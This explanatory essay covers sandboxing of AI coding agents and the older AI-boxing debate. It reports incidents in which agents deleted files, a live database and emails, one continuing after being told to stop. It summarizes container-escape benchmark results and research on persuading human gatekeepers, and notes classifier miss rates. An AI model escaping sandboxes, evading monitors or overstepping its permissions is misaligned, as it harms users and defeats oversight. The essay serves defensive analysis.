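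Process sandboxes and containers differ mainly in what they expose by default. A process sandbox lets the agent read files anywhere on the computer unless a rule blocks them, so a secret file stays readable if someone forgets to block it. A container exposes only the host folders that someone has shared with it. A virtual machine adds more separation by running its own kernel, and Anthropic recommends one when a security policy requires that degree of separation.

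These advantages come with drawbacks, which is why most local products use process sandboxes. Cursor's engineers rejected containers on the Mac because they could run only Linux programs, and virtual machines because they started too slowly and used too much memory. Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Cowork anyway, because the typical office worker can't judge whether a command is safe. It originally ran the whole agent inside, but Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies' security software also couldn't monitor what happened inside the virtual machine.

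Strong isolation doesn't protect a folder that the user shares with the agent. Docker Sandboxes runs agents in small virtual machines and blocks web traffic unless a rule allows it. But according to Docker's *Default security posture*, the agent works directly on the user's real project files and its changes take effect immediately, so if it deletes the project, it deletes the original.

Users can combine the approaches by running a process sandbox inside a container, but the inner sandbox may need kernel features that the container blocks. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that the inner sandbox may then "fall back silently", so a user might believe there are two barriers when there is only one.

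### Four routine mistakes

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 of his files. He later deleted the post, and nobody seems to have confirmed the story independently. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. One of its jobs was to rebuild a test copy of the project, which contained 614 Windows "junctions", folders that point to another location on the computer, in this case the live files.

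The agent wrote a script to clear out the old copy. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the script had a safeguard for junctions, but it missed the folders nested further down. In 103 seconds, the script deleted 55,550 files, only 7,332 of which were in the old copy. It also destroyed the Git history, and the developer had no backup elsewhere.

Whether a sandbox would have prevented this depends on where the live files were. If they were outside the folder the agent was allowed to change, a file limit should have stopped the script, as long as the sandbox checked where each junction led. If they were inside that folder, the sandbox would have allowed the deletions, though Codex's rule against changing `.git` would probably have saved the history. Cowork has a setting that lets the agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them, which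 would have blocked the deletions. If the developer was running Claude Code directly on Windows, its own sandbox would not have helped, because it isn't available there.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the second mistake on X in April 2026, writing that an agent had erased three months of customer data in nine seconds. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Crane blamed Cursor and the Claude Opus model it was running, among others, while many people online blamed Crane. A later blog post, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), adds that the agent had found an access key in the company's code and used it to reach the live database.

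If that account is right, file limits alone would not have prevented the loss, because the key was in the project and the database was on another company's servers. A network limit would have prevented it if the database's address was not on the allowlist and nobody approved the connection. Keeping the key out of the project would also have prevented it, and would have protected the company from human mistakes as well.

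An allowlist helps less when the agent needs some access to the service it could damage. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. If both databases are at the same address, a domain filter can't allow one and block the other. The agent would need a key that works only on the test database.

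An ordinary sandbox would not have helped Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, who gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her Gmail account in February 2026. She had first tried it on a test account, where it worked properly. In her main account, according to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and carried on when she told it to stop. Yue had given the agent access to the mailbox and the deletions happened on Google's servers, so it didn't have to get past any limit. Read-only access would have prevented the deletions, but it would also have prevented the agent from tidying her inbox.

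## Can an agent break through the sandbox's software?

An agent can already break out of a badly configured or unpatched container, at least when told to try. There is less evidence about well-maintained containers, and the most systematic test of container escapes did not cover hypervisors.

The software objection is that isolation software has flaws and a clever enough AI will find one. Few people dispute the first part, since Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy found that every major product they checked had recently had a critical flaw. The second part was hard to check when there were no AI agents to test. If the sandbox has a published flaw that nobody has fixed, an agent could get out with much less skill than writers on boxing imagined. They pictured a superhuman hacker that notices what every human expert has missed.

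### How SandboxEscapeBench works

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) tested the second step in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. They work at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. Their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks in which a model starts inside a container and has to read a file on the machine outside it.

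That outside machine is itself a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still cut off from the physical computer underneath. The file holds a secret string, and the model succeeds only if it submits exactly that string, so nobody has to judge whether it escaped.

The model has a command line and an internet connection but no search tool. In most tasks it also has administrator rights inside the container. Its instructions tell it that it is helping a security company, that it is in a container and that its goal is to get out. They do not tell it what is wrong with the container.

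Eight of the tasks depend on a setup mistake, such as giving the container privileges it does not need. The other ten use flaws in the Linux kernel, in the programs that start containers, or in Kubernetes, a system for managing large numbers of containers. Public catalogs list these flaws under the years 2016 to 2024. A security expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5, and two other experts' independent ratings were mostly within a point. A professional who knows container escapes would need an estimated one to two hours for a level 5 task and under ten minutes for a level 1 task.

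### Setup mistakes and published flaws

The researchers first ran nine models, with five trials per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per trial. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both succeeded in 40% of trials at level 3, and the researchers reported no successes at levels 4 and 5. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of its trials and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, in 16%.

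These results were soon out of date. Within two months of publishing the benchmark in March 2026, the researchers had tested newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, solved every task at least once. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

The update gives Opus 4.5's earlier result as 56% of "samples", which seems to conflict with 0.49. The 56% is probably the share of tasks the model solved at least once, since it solved 10 of the 18. If so, it is comparable with Mythos Preview's 100%, but it is not the chance that a single trial succeeds. That chance rose from about 0.5 to 0.84.

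The paper's main text and appendix also differ, less seriously, on Opus 4.5's results. The appendix lists an overall success rate of 0.52 and two successes on a level 5 task, where the main text has none. Both overall rates could come from 44 successes, divided by the 84 counted trials in the appendix and by the 90 planned trials in the main text. The paper does not explain the difference at level 5.

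Sorting the appendix's results by the cause of the weakness shows more than the overall scores do. Some totals in the table are below 40 or 50 because a few trials are missing from the appendix.

| Model | Token limit per trial | Successful trials: setup mistakes | Successful trials: published flaws | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 39 of 40 | 5 of 49 | 9 of 18 |
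| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 38 of 38 | 6 of 46 | 10 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 40 of 40 | 19 of 50 | 14 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 36 of 40 | 22 of 50 | 15 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 37 of 37 | 22 of 50 | 14 of 18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 39 of 40 | 37 of 50 | 18 of 18 |

The best models of late 2025 almost always escaped when the container had a setup mistake, but only about one time in eight or ten when it had a published software flaw. Nearly all the progress since then has been on software flaws, which Mythos Preview used to escape about three times in four. Some of that gain may come from a token limit 40 times higher rather than from better models, but the limit can't explain why Mythos Preview did so much better than the other three models that had the same one. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*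 also found a "step up" in a separate test, with the largest gains on simulated attacks that take many steps.

The difficulty levels are a poor guide to how often models succeed. Mythos Preview succeeded in 87% of its trials at level 5 but only 30% at level 4. Level 4 contains two tasks, both involving Kubernetes, and one of the other experts had rated both at level 3.

### What more computation buys

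In the first round, each tenfold increase in tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. A defender can't judge a model's ability to escape just by knowing which model it is, because the same model is more dangerous when it can use more tokens.

Attempts are also cheap. According to Marchand and colleagues, many of the first-round trials cost about a dollar. An attack that works one time in five has about a 99% chance of working at least once in 20 tries, which would cost about $20 at that price. A trial that used all 100 million tokens would cost far more.

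However, retrying helps with some flaws and not others. Opus 4.5 scored 0.40 at level 3 because it nearly always solved three of the seven tasks and never solved the other four. More attempts would add little on the first three, and on the other four the model may have lacked a skill that no number of short attempts could replace. If it had instead had a 40% chance on each task, five trials would have produced at least one success on a given task 92% of the time.

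The researchers saw a similar difference in how many tokens the successful trials used. On one task, the successes clustered in a narrow range, which suggests that the model had to do a minimum amount of work. One long attempt would then be a better use of money than several short ones. On another task, some successes came after a short search and others after a long one, so many short attempts in parallel might work better.

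A score of zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. After five failures in five trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate still reaches 43%. Marchand and colleagues warn that failing at a given budget doesn't prove a model can't exploit a flaw.

In another version, they told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 what the weakness was. The hint helped both models a lot when they had fewer than 100,000 tokens, which suggests that finding the weakness takes up much of the early effort. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks but barely changed GPT-5's. This matters for prompt injection because an outsider who knows about a weakness could describe it in the planted text, and the agent could then try to exploit it without having to find it first.

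### When the agent crashes its own sandbox

In the longer trials, models sometimes crashed the sandbox while attacking it and could not run any more commands, a problem that had not appeared in the first round. Attacks on the kernel typically froze the whole virtual machine, while attacks on the container software usually broke only the container. The median crash came 11% of the way through the trial.

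Crashes account for a large share of the newer models' failures. They occurred in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed trials, 20 of Opus 4.6's 31, 19 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 30 and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. The success rates may therefore understate what these models could do with a fresh container after each crash. On the harder tasks, success rates stopped rising with more tokens. Marchand and colleagues attribute this largely to crashes, though they call the finding inconclusive.

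The researchers count a crash as a failure because, in real use, it would attract attention and end the agent's ability to act. That seems right for a company that monitors its agents. It is less convincing for a developer working alone, who might assume the container had frozen for some ordinary reason, restart it and ask the agent to carry on, giving it another attempt. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy argue that an AI loses its progress when it sets off an alarm, but this applies to a crash only if somebody treats it as an alarm.

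### From a planted weakness to a real sandbox

SandboxEscapeBench gives every container a weakness and tells every model to look for it, so it measures how often an agent finds and exploits a weakness that is there. The chance that an attempt on a real sandbox succeeds is that rate multiplied by the chance that the sandbox has a weakness the agent could use. For example, if one sandbox in fifty had a serious setup mistake, an agent that exploits such mistakes 98% of the time would escape from about 2% of sandboxes when it tried.

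This kind of average can mislead a company that uses one configuration everywhere, because either all its sandboxes contain the mistake or none do. No one seems to have a good estimate of *w* either. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary of the benchmark, describes the setup mistakes as common in the real world and likely to arise in developers' tools and quickly built prototypes. That is a plausible judgment by people who run such systems, but it is not a measurement.

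The benchmark's history supports it, though. The researchers built the containers to test for escapes, yet during development models found four ways out that the researchers had left open by accident. Two used default login details that the researchers had left on the virtual machine, and the other two used known kernel flaws other than the planted ones. In one case, the model recalled a default key that had been public for years.

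The agents were told to escape, so the results are hard to apply to everyday use. In the earlier formula, they concern *s* and not *a*, the chance that an agent tries at all. Even with the instruction, the scores partly reflect willingness. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of its trials, far below the older GPT-5, and in 92% of its failures it gave up before using all its tokens. It also used refusal language in about 46% of its trials, often saying that it needed authorization. An outsider might overcome that reluctance with a more convincing story, so a low score does not always mean low ability.

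Some of the benchmark's conditions made escape easier than it would be in practice, because nobody was watching for attacks and the models did not have to hide what they were doing. Others made it harder, because the models could not search the web, keep notes between trials or use anything beyond a simple agent program. Marchand and colleagues expect that better tools might raise the scores.

The results also apply less directly to the process sandboxes in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. They normally run commands with the user's ordinary rights, so an agent would not start with the administrator rights it had in most of the benchmark's containers. But like containers, they share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could defeat them too if the agent could reach it from inside.

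An agent doesn't always need to attack the isolation software to reach systems outside the sandbox. A model that AISI was testing accessed the developer platform GitHub, but AISI did not count this as a sandbox escape because its testers had deliberately allowed internet access.

### Can models find flaws that nobody has published?

If a sandbox has no setup mistakes and all its software is up to date, the agent needs a zero-day to escape, which is a flaw that nobody has fixed, usually because nobody has reported it. SandboxEscapeBench deliberately excludes zero-days so that models can be compared on a fixed set of weaknesses. According to AISI, every successful escape in the benchmark's first round used a flaw or mistake of a kind that was already public. AISI also keeps a private set of tasks for its own tests.

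Models can find new flaws in other kinds of software. Marchand and colleagues cite a Google AI agent that found one in the database program SQLite in 2024, and CyberGym, a benchmark drawn from 188 open-source projects, during which agents found 34 zero-days. These discoveries don't show how hard it would be to escape from a fully patched sandbox. The agent would need a flaw in a program it could reach from inside, and would then have to turn that flaw into an attack that worked without crashing the machine. It might also need to combine several flaws.

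Kernels and hypervisors are unlikely to be exempt from AI searches for flaws. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre expects people to use AI extensively to look for flaws in open-source software, because anyone can read the code. The Linux kernel, the main container programs and some widely used hypervisors are all open source. Experts have examined this code for years, which should make new flaws harder to find than in a neglected project. But any remaining flaws are ones that human reviewers missed, and a model that searches differently might find some of them.

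An agent doesn't need a zero-day if it can exploit a published flaw before the operator installs the fix. In a 2024 study that Marchand and colleagues cite, GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of recently published flaws, while agents in a later benchmark of web applications exploited 13%. Both results are for older models. If Mythos Preview's performance on published flaws is any guide, taking weeks to install a kernel update is riskier than it used to be, even if no model ever finds a new kernel flaw by itself.

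### Why the NCSC recommends a hypervisor

The researchers advise treating ordinary Docker containers as insufficient by default. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reached a similar view before the benchmark existed. According to Marchand and colleagues, the NCSC cautions that the separation a shared kernel provides is generally not a strong enough security boundary by itself. It recommends hypervisor isolation as a "bare minimum", with a container inside the virtual machine to remove network access and privileges the program does not need.

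SandboxEscapeBench protects its own computers the same way, by running the container inside a virtual machine. An agent that escapes the container then needs a second weakness, either in the hypervisor or in how the virtual machine is connected to the host. If an agent could escape the container in 74% of attempts and the hypervisor in 1%, it would escape both in about 0.7%, assuming that success against one layer does not make success against the other more likely. The 1% is only an illustration, since the benchmark did not test hypervisors.

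Lecture slides on operating-system security from the University of Edinburgh give the usual reason for trusting hypervisors more. A hypervisor can be much smaller than a full operating system, so people can review it more easily. The slides put this as a slightly skeptical question, and they also warn of security problems between virtual machines, because people still need to share data between them and often improvise a way. In SandboxEscapeBench, models used default login details to get from the container to the virtual machine over the network, without attacking the container software. A similar mistake between a virtual machine and its host would let an agent bypass the hypervisor.

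NVIDIA advises using a virtual machine or something similar to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's, and Docker's agent sandboxes do this. Marchand and colleagues report that very large hosting companies generally use small virtual machines or a substitute kernel that handles a program's requests before they reach the real one. But they found that much of the open-source software for agents still relies on ordinary containers, which are faster and work with more programs.

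The NCSC published further advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents had acted without permission. The advice is interim, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* notes that formal guidance will replace it. The NCSC now warns explicitly that agents might discover and exploit setup mistakes or software flaws in the controls around them. As Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, describes it, the advice includes these measures:

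- **Isolation of the computer.** The NCSC sets out a scale that runs from an agent sharing a machine with other work, without any isolation, to an agent on dedicated hardware. It recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks that each is set up correctly.
- **Isolation from the network.** A four-level scale runs from unrestricted access to no outside connection at all, with the model running locally. For particularly risky work, the NCSC considers a disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded in advance, the most robust choice.
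- **Limits on damage.** Each agent should have its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and credentials that expire as soon as is practical.
- **Monitoring and shutdown.** Organizations should watch agents in real time, protect the logs from tampering and be able to "pull the plug" at once. This may mean cutting the agent's connections to the network and to the model as well as stopping its program.

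The strictest network setting comes close to the sealed hardware discussed in the boxing debate. Most users of the leading models can't adopt it because they can't run those models locally, but they could still run the agent's commands on dedicated hardware.

The NCSC's advice is to assume that the isolation may fail, and to ensure that an agent that escapes has few credentials and little time. Monitoring and limits on damage matter for this reason, although they do not make an escape less likely to succeed. This advice departs from the boxing argument's premise that nobody can undo an escape.

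### Can defenders find the flaws first?

The developers of a kernel or hypervisor can also use these models to search their code for vulnerabilities before they release it, and each further attempt raises their chance of finding one. Unlike an agent inside a sandbox, they can work openly, crash as many test machines as they like and change the code.

*Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which AISI produced with the NCSC, lists system hardening as one of three ways defenders could use advanced AI. How much hardening helps depends on whether defenders can find and fix nearly all the flaws. A small hypervisor may have few enough that, by searching repeatedly, defenders can fix nearly all those that a given model could find. A large kernel that changes every week gains new flaws while its developers fix old ones. A more capable model can also find flaws that earlier searches could not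 have detected, which gives an advantage to whoever uses it first.

In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, calls it an "inconvenient truth" that attacks using AI will grow while automated defense might struggle to keep up. The obstacle he describes is more organizational than technical: defenders have to show that a scan or a change will not harm the business, while attackers do not care if their tools break something. Searching for flaws before release avoids much of this difficulty because the software is not yet in use. Installing the fix on a working system can still cause disruption, and an organization that delays the update for that reason remains exposed to a flaw that is now public.

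Software developers can't patch setup mistakes, so each operator has to find the ones in its own sandboxes. Marchand and colleagues suggest that developers test their configurations with SandboxEscapeBench. An operator could go further and ask a capable model to escape from a disposable copy of the sandbox before using the real one. The models' near-perfect record on setup mistakes makes them well suited to this check, and each attempt costs about a dollar.

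## Can an agent get a person to let it out?

Agents can already get people to approve dangerous actions, mostly because those people have stopped reading the requests. Current models are also more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations about politics and charity. There is much less evidence that a model could talk a careful, trained operator into breaking a rule.

Yudkowsky tried to demonstrate the people objection with a game in which a human plays the AI.

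### The AI-box experiment

In the AI-box experiment, two people talk over text chat for at least two hours. One plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who may decide beforehand never to let the AI out. If the AI is still in the box at the end, the person playing it pays the gatekeeper a small sum.

Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July 2002 for $20. He won both. The players had agreed on only two rules, secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol afterwards, though he says he had followed its rules for the AI in both games.

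Under the protocol, the AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" doesn't count. The gatekeeper can refuse without giving a reason and can drop out of character, but has to keep talking, can't consult friends, and must accept whatever the AI player says about the results of any test. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can declare that the AI has provided one.

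Yudkowsky later played three more games, which he describes in his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* People had begun offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose.

Justin Corwin ran a longer series of 26 trials. According to the Alignment Forum entry, he set no time limit and approached his subjects himself, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had come to him. The entry says that he and Yudkowsky got out on "many - but not all" occasions, but gives no separate count for Corwin.

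Others have since played the game with mixed results. Tuxedage lost as the AI in January 2013 and won later that year against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic, according to his post *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*. He prepared a script and relied heavily on emotional pressure. He had called the AI's task "ridiculously easy", but in the post he tells gatekeepers that they should win by default, and he later lost two more games. After "a fair bit of thought", SoundLogic no longer stood by the decision to release the AI. Such a change of mind would come too late with a real superintelligence, but it might come in time with an agent if the user can cancel the permission before the agent has done much with it.

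### What the games can show

Yudkowsky designed the game for people who said that no words could ever persuade them. A single sincere gatekeeper who gives in refutes the claim that nobody could be persuaded. A human played the AI, so the result doesn't depend on superhuman intelligence.

The games can't show how often persuasion would work, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". His three wins in five games would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample. They were far from random, because his policy was to play only against people who wanted to box a transhuman AI and said they couldn't imagine how it would persuade them. The later challengers seemed merely curious to him.

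Yudkowsky's two losses therefore have at least two possible explanations. *AI-box experiment*, a wiki article that mocks him, claims that he beat his own followers and lost to outsiders. The gatekeepers may also have resisted harder because they had thousands of dollars to lose. If the money made the difference, operators whose jobs depend on following the rules might also resist, but two games are too few to show which explanation is right.

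The secrecy makes this harder to resolve. In a July 2002 message, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky said he didn't want readers of the transcripts to say, "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that." That concern is reasonable, since an AI could choose a different argument for each gatekeeper. But without transcripts, readers can't tell whether the winning arguments would work outside the game. For example, a gatekeeper who worries about AI might release a pretend AI to draw attention to the danger, which would be no reason to release a real one.

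Many readers still doubt that anyone could talk them into letting the AI out. In the comments on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*, another player's account of losing, one reader offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could persuade them. That bet makes sense only if the reader's chance of giving in is below one in eleven. Yudkowsky's first two gatekeepers were also confident, and both let him out.

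### Today's gatekeepers

In Yudkowsky's game, the gatekeeper has both the power and the right to release the AI. Yudkowsky noted that if security were lax, a real AI might instead persuade "a night janitor with a cellphone", but left that possibility out of the game. Several people around an agent sandbox are more like the janitor, because each can open part of it but was not chosen to guard it.

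The user who answers permission prompts can approve a command or a connection. The administrator who writes the allowlist makes fewer decisions, but each one may apply to every agent in the company. The maintainer of an outside software project decides whether to accept code from strangers, and any harmful code they accept may run on many computers outside the sandbox. Maintainers never agreed to guard anyone's agent and may not know that an agent wrote the code. AISI has reported a case of pressure on a maintainer.

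Users who approve an agent's commands need to be persuaded of much less than Yudkowsky's gatekeeper did. They usually think each command is part of the task, and they never have to decide whether to set an AI free.

### How often people say yes

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of individual permission requests, up from the 93% behind Anthropic's earlier worry about approval fatigue. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are routine and deserve approval. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they do push back when they have something substantial to judge. But they may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so the figure is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous plan.

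An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

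Anthropic was using the study to support a product change. The testers also had less to lose than developers normally do, because they worked in a test environment where a destructive command would not have deleted their own files. Developers on their own machines might well be more careful, so 13.6% may be too low for them. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the drop during the session, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

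In this study, about 86% of the dangerous requests succeeded without any attempt at persuasion, so persuasion could have added at most 14 percentage points, or about 5 late in a session. For a user who answers prompts all day, inattention is therefore a much bigger risk than persuasion. The agent doesn't need to plan to cause that inattention, since an ordinary afternoon's work can produce the 50 harmless prompts that wear the user down.

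Many users have also stopped answering prompts one at a time. Anthropic found that 62% had used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that automatically allow some shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing any command.

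It would be valuable to have comparable figures for administrators and maintainers, who make fewer decisions and have more time for each. Fatigue is probably a smaller problem for them, so persuasion could make more of a difference.

### How persuasive current models are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on persuasion. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

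The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
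| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. It produced no statistically clear improvement. The best individual debater shifted opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9 in the first two experiments. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders.

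The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and responded in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuasiveness also closely followed the number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or not they were true, and participants mostly could not tell which ones were false.

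A permission prompt shows the gatekeeper a short command and perhaps a sentence of explanation, which leaves little room for many claims. An administrator who reads a long, well-documented case for a new rule is more exposed to that kind of persuasion. Keeping requests short might remove some of the AI's advantage, but it also gives an honest agent less space to explain itself.

This kind of persuasion doesn't seem to require the most capable models. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes an earlier study that tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants. Hackenburg, who also worked on that study, says in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that very small models can be fine-tuned to persuade as well as massive proprietary ones. An agent might therefore be persuasive even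 if it is poor at hacking.

### From a donation to a broken rule

Persuading someone to give away part of a £1 bonus is very different from persuading a trained operator to break a rule. The donors broke no rule and didn't have to answer to anyone for their choice. People who changed an opinion on a survey had even less at stake. An operator may have written instructions, a colleague to ask and a job to lose, and can refuse without winning the argument. The participants had also agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 10 to 14 minutes, whereas a busy operator could just end the conversation.

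The researchers also instructed the models to persuade people, so the experiments measured the models' ability to persuade, not how often an agent would try to persuade an operator without being asked.

In other ways, an operator might be easier to persuade than the people in the experiments. Those participants were talking to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship, so the AI's lead may not extend to people the audience already trusts. With a coding agent, the trusted party could be the AI, because the operator may have watched it do good work for months. The operator and the agent also share the goal of finishing the task. The agent doesn't have to change the operator's values if it can convince them that a particular command is safe, and the participants were poor at spotting false claims.

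It is also unclear whether expertise or suspicion of AI offers much protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

Five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading would help against an AI that needs lasting support from its keepers, but much less when an operator only has to agree long enough to click "approve".

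A more direct test would give trained operators a written rule and a realistic job, then have an agent argue for an exception. No one has run such a test, so we don't know how often an agent would succeed against an attentive operator. The evidence so far supports only the conclusion that current models are persuasive enough to make an attempt worth worrying about.

### Would fixed rules remove the gatekeeper?

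One reply is to stop asking people for approval and have the operating system enforce a fixed list of permitted files and network addresses, which leaves the agent nobody to persuade. This works well as long as the list stays the same. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. A person has to do that configuring, so the agent may again have someone to persuade.

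Fixed rules therefore replace many small decisions with a few large ones. That is usually an improvement, because an administrator can consider a rule calmly, ask a colleague to check it, and decide without the agent in the conversation. But a mistake also has a larger effect, because wrongly adding a website to the allowlist lets through every later connection to it, while wrongly approving a command lets through one action. An agent could still influence the administrator's decision by reporting, perhaps truthfully, that the current rule keeps making its task fail.

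Another reply is to use a second model to screen the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default on several plans in August 2026, a classifier checks each action and blocks those it labels dangerous. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and it did not get worse as sessions went on. The human testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding an inattentive person behind the classifier would have helped very little.

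A classifier can also miss attacks. In tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, the classifier initially missed 12%, and it still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. An agent that happens to find a type of attack the classifier misses could use it repeatedly, whereas a human reviewer's lapses are less predictable.

Claude Code's auto mode also returns to manual approvals if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. The user, possibly hours into a session, then has to judge requests from an agent that has just tried several actions the classifier flagged as dangerous. The blocks might make the user more alert, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that. A safer design would stop the session at that point, or send the request to someone who has not already spent hours approving requests.

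## Can a sandbox be useful and still be closed?

No sandbox can be completely closed and still useful, because people have to take something out of it. They can limit what comes out and how much harm it could do, but each limit reduces the work they can get from the agent. A coding agent's sandbox has very wide openings, and the agent can do damage through them without being hostile.

The openings objection is that whatever makes a confined AI useful is also a way out, and that the AI can have influence without getting out because people act on what it produces. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that an AI in a perfect box, where only its answers get out, can still affect the world through them. Its advice might even lead to its release several steps later, without the person who took the advice deciding to let it out.

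In *Tracekit Box*, Ghosh (2026) describes the same conflict for coding agents. Even a small job, such as upgrading a package, needs a network connection, credentials and a way to hand back the work. Data can leave over the network, the agent can send away any key it can read, and the work it hands back can change files nobody has reviewed.

### An oracle with three answers

*Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, discusses how to severely limit communication between an oracle and its keepers. The oracle could answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which would leave no room for a persuasive speech. Its keepers would reset it after each answer, so it could not remember earlier questions or learn how a particular keeper reacts.

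A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A choice among three options carries at most log2(3), or about 1.58 bits. An oracle that can plan across answers could use twenty three-way answers to send any one of 3^20 messages, or about 3.5 billion.

Resetting the oracle's memory may not be enough to prevent such planning. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine keepers who are confident that any 5-bit message is safe but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. The keepers could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. Each half would be safe by itself, but the two together could form a dangerous message. A single oracle could do the same over two questions if its goal depended on what happened after the first. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want each oracle's only goal to be the reward for its current answer,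 and the keepers to check and reward that answer before asking for the next. This works only if the keepers can tell whether half an answer is correct.

A very short answer can also do harm if it is wrong and someone relies on it. If a keeper asks whether a new drug is safe, a false "yes" could kill people, even though it carries less than two bits.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose an oracle that can give long answers. Its keepers usually switch it off without a reward before they read its answer. Occasionally, at random, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. The oracle gets a reward only for these hidden answers, so it has no reason to manipulate a reader.

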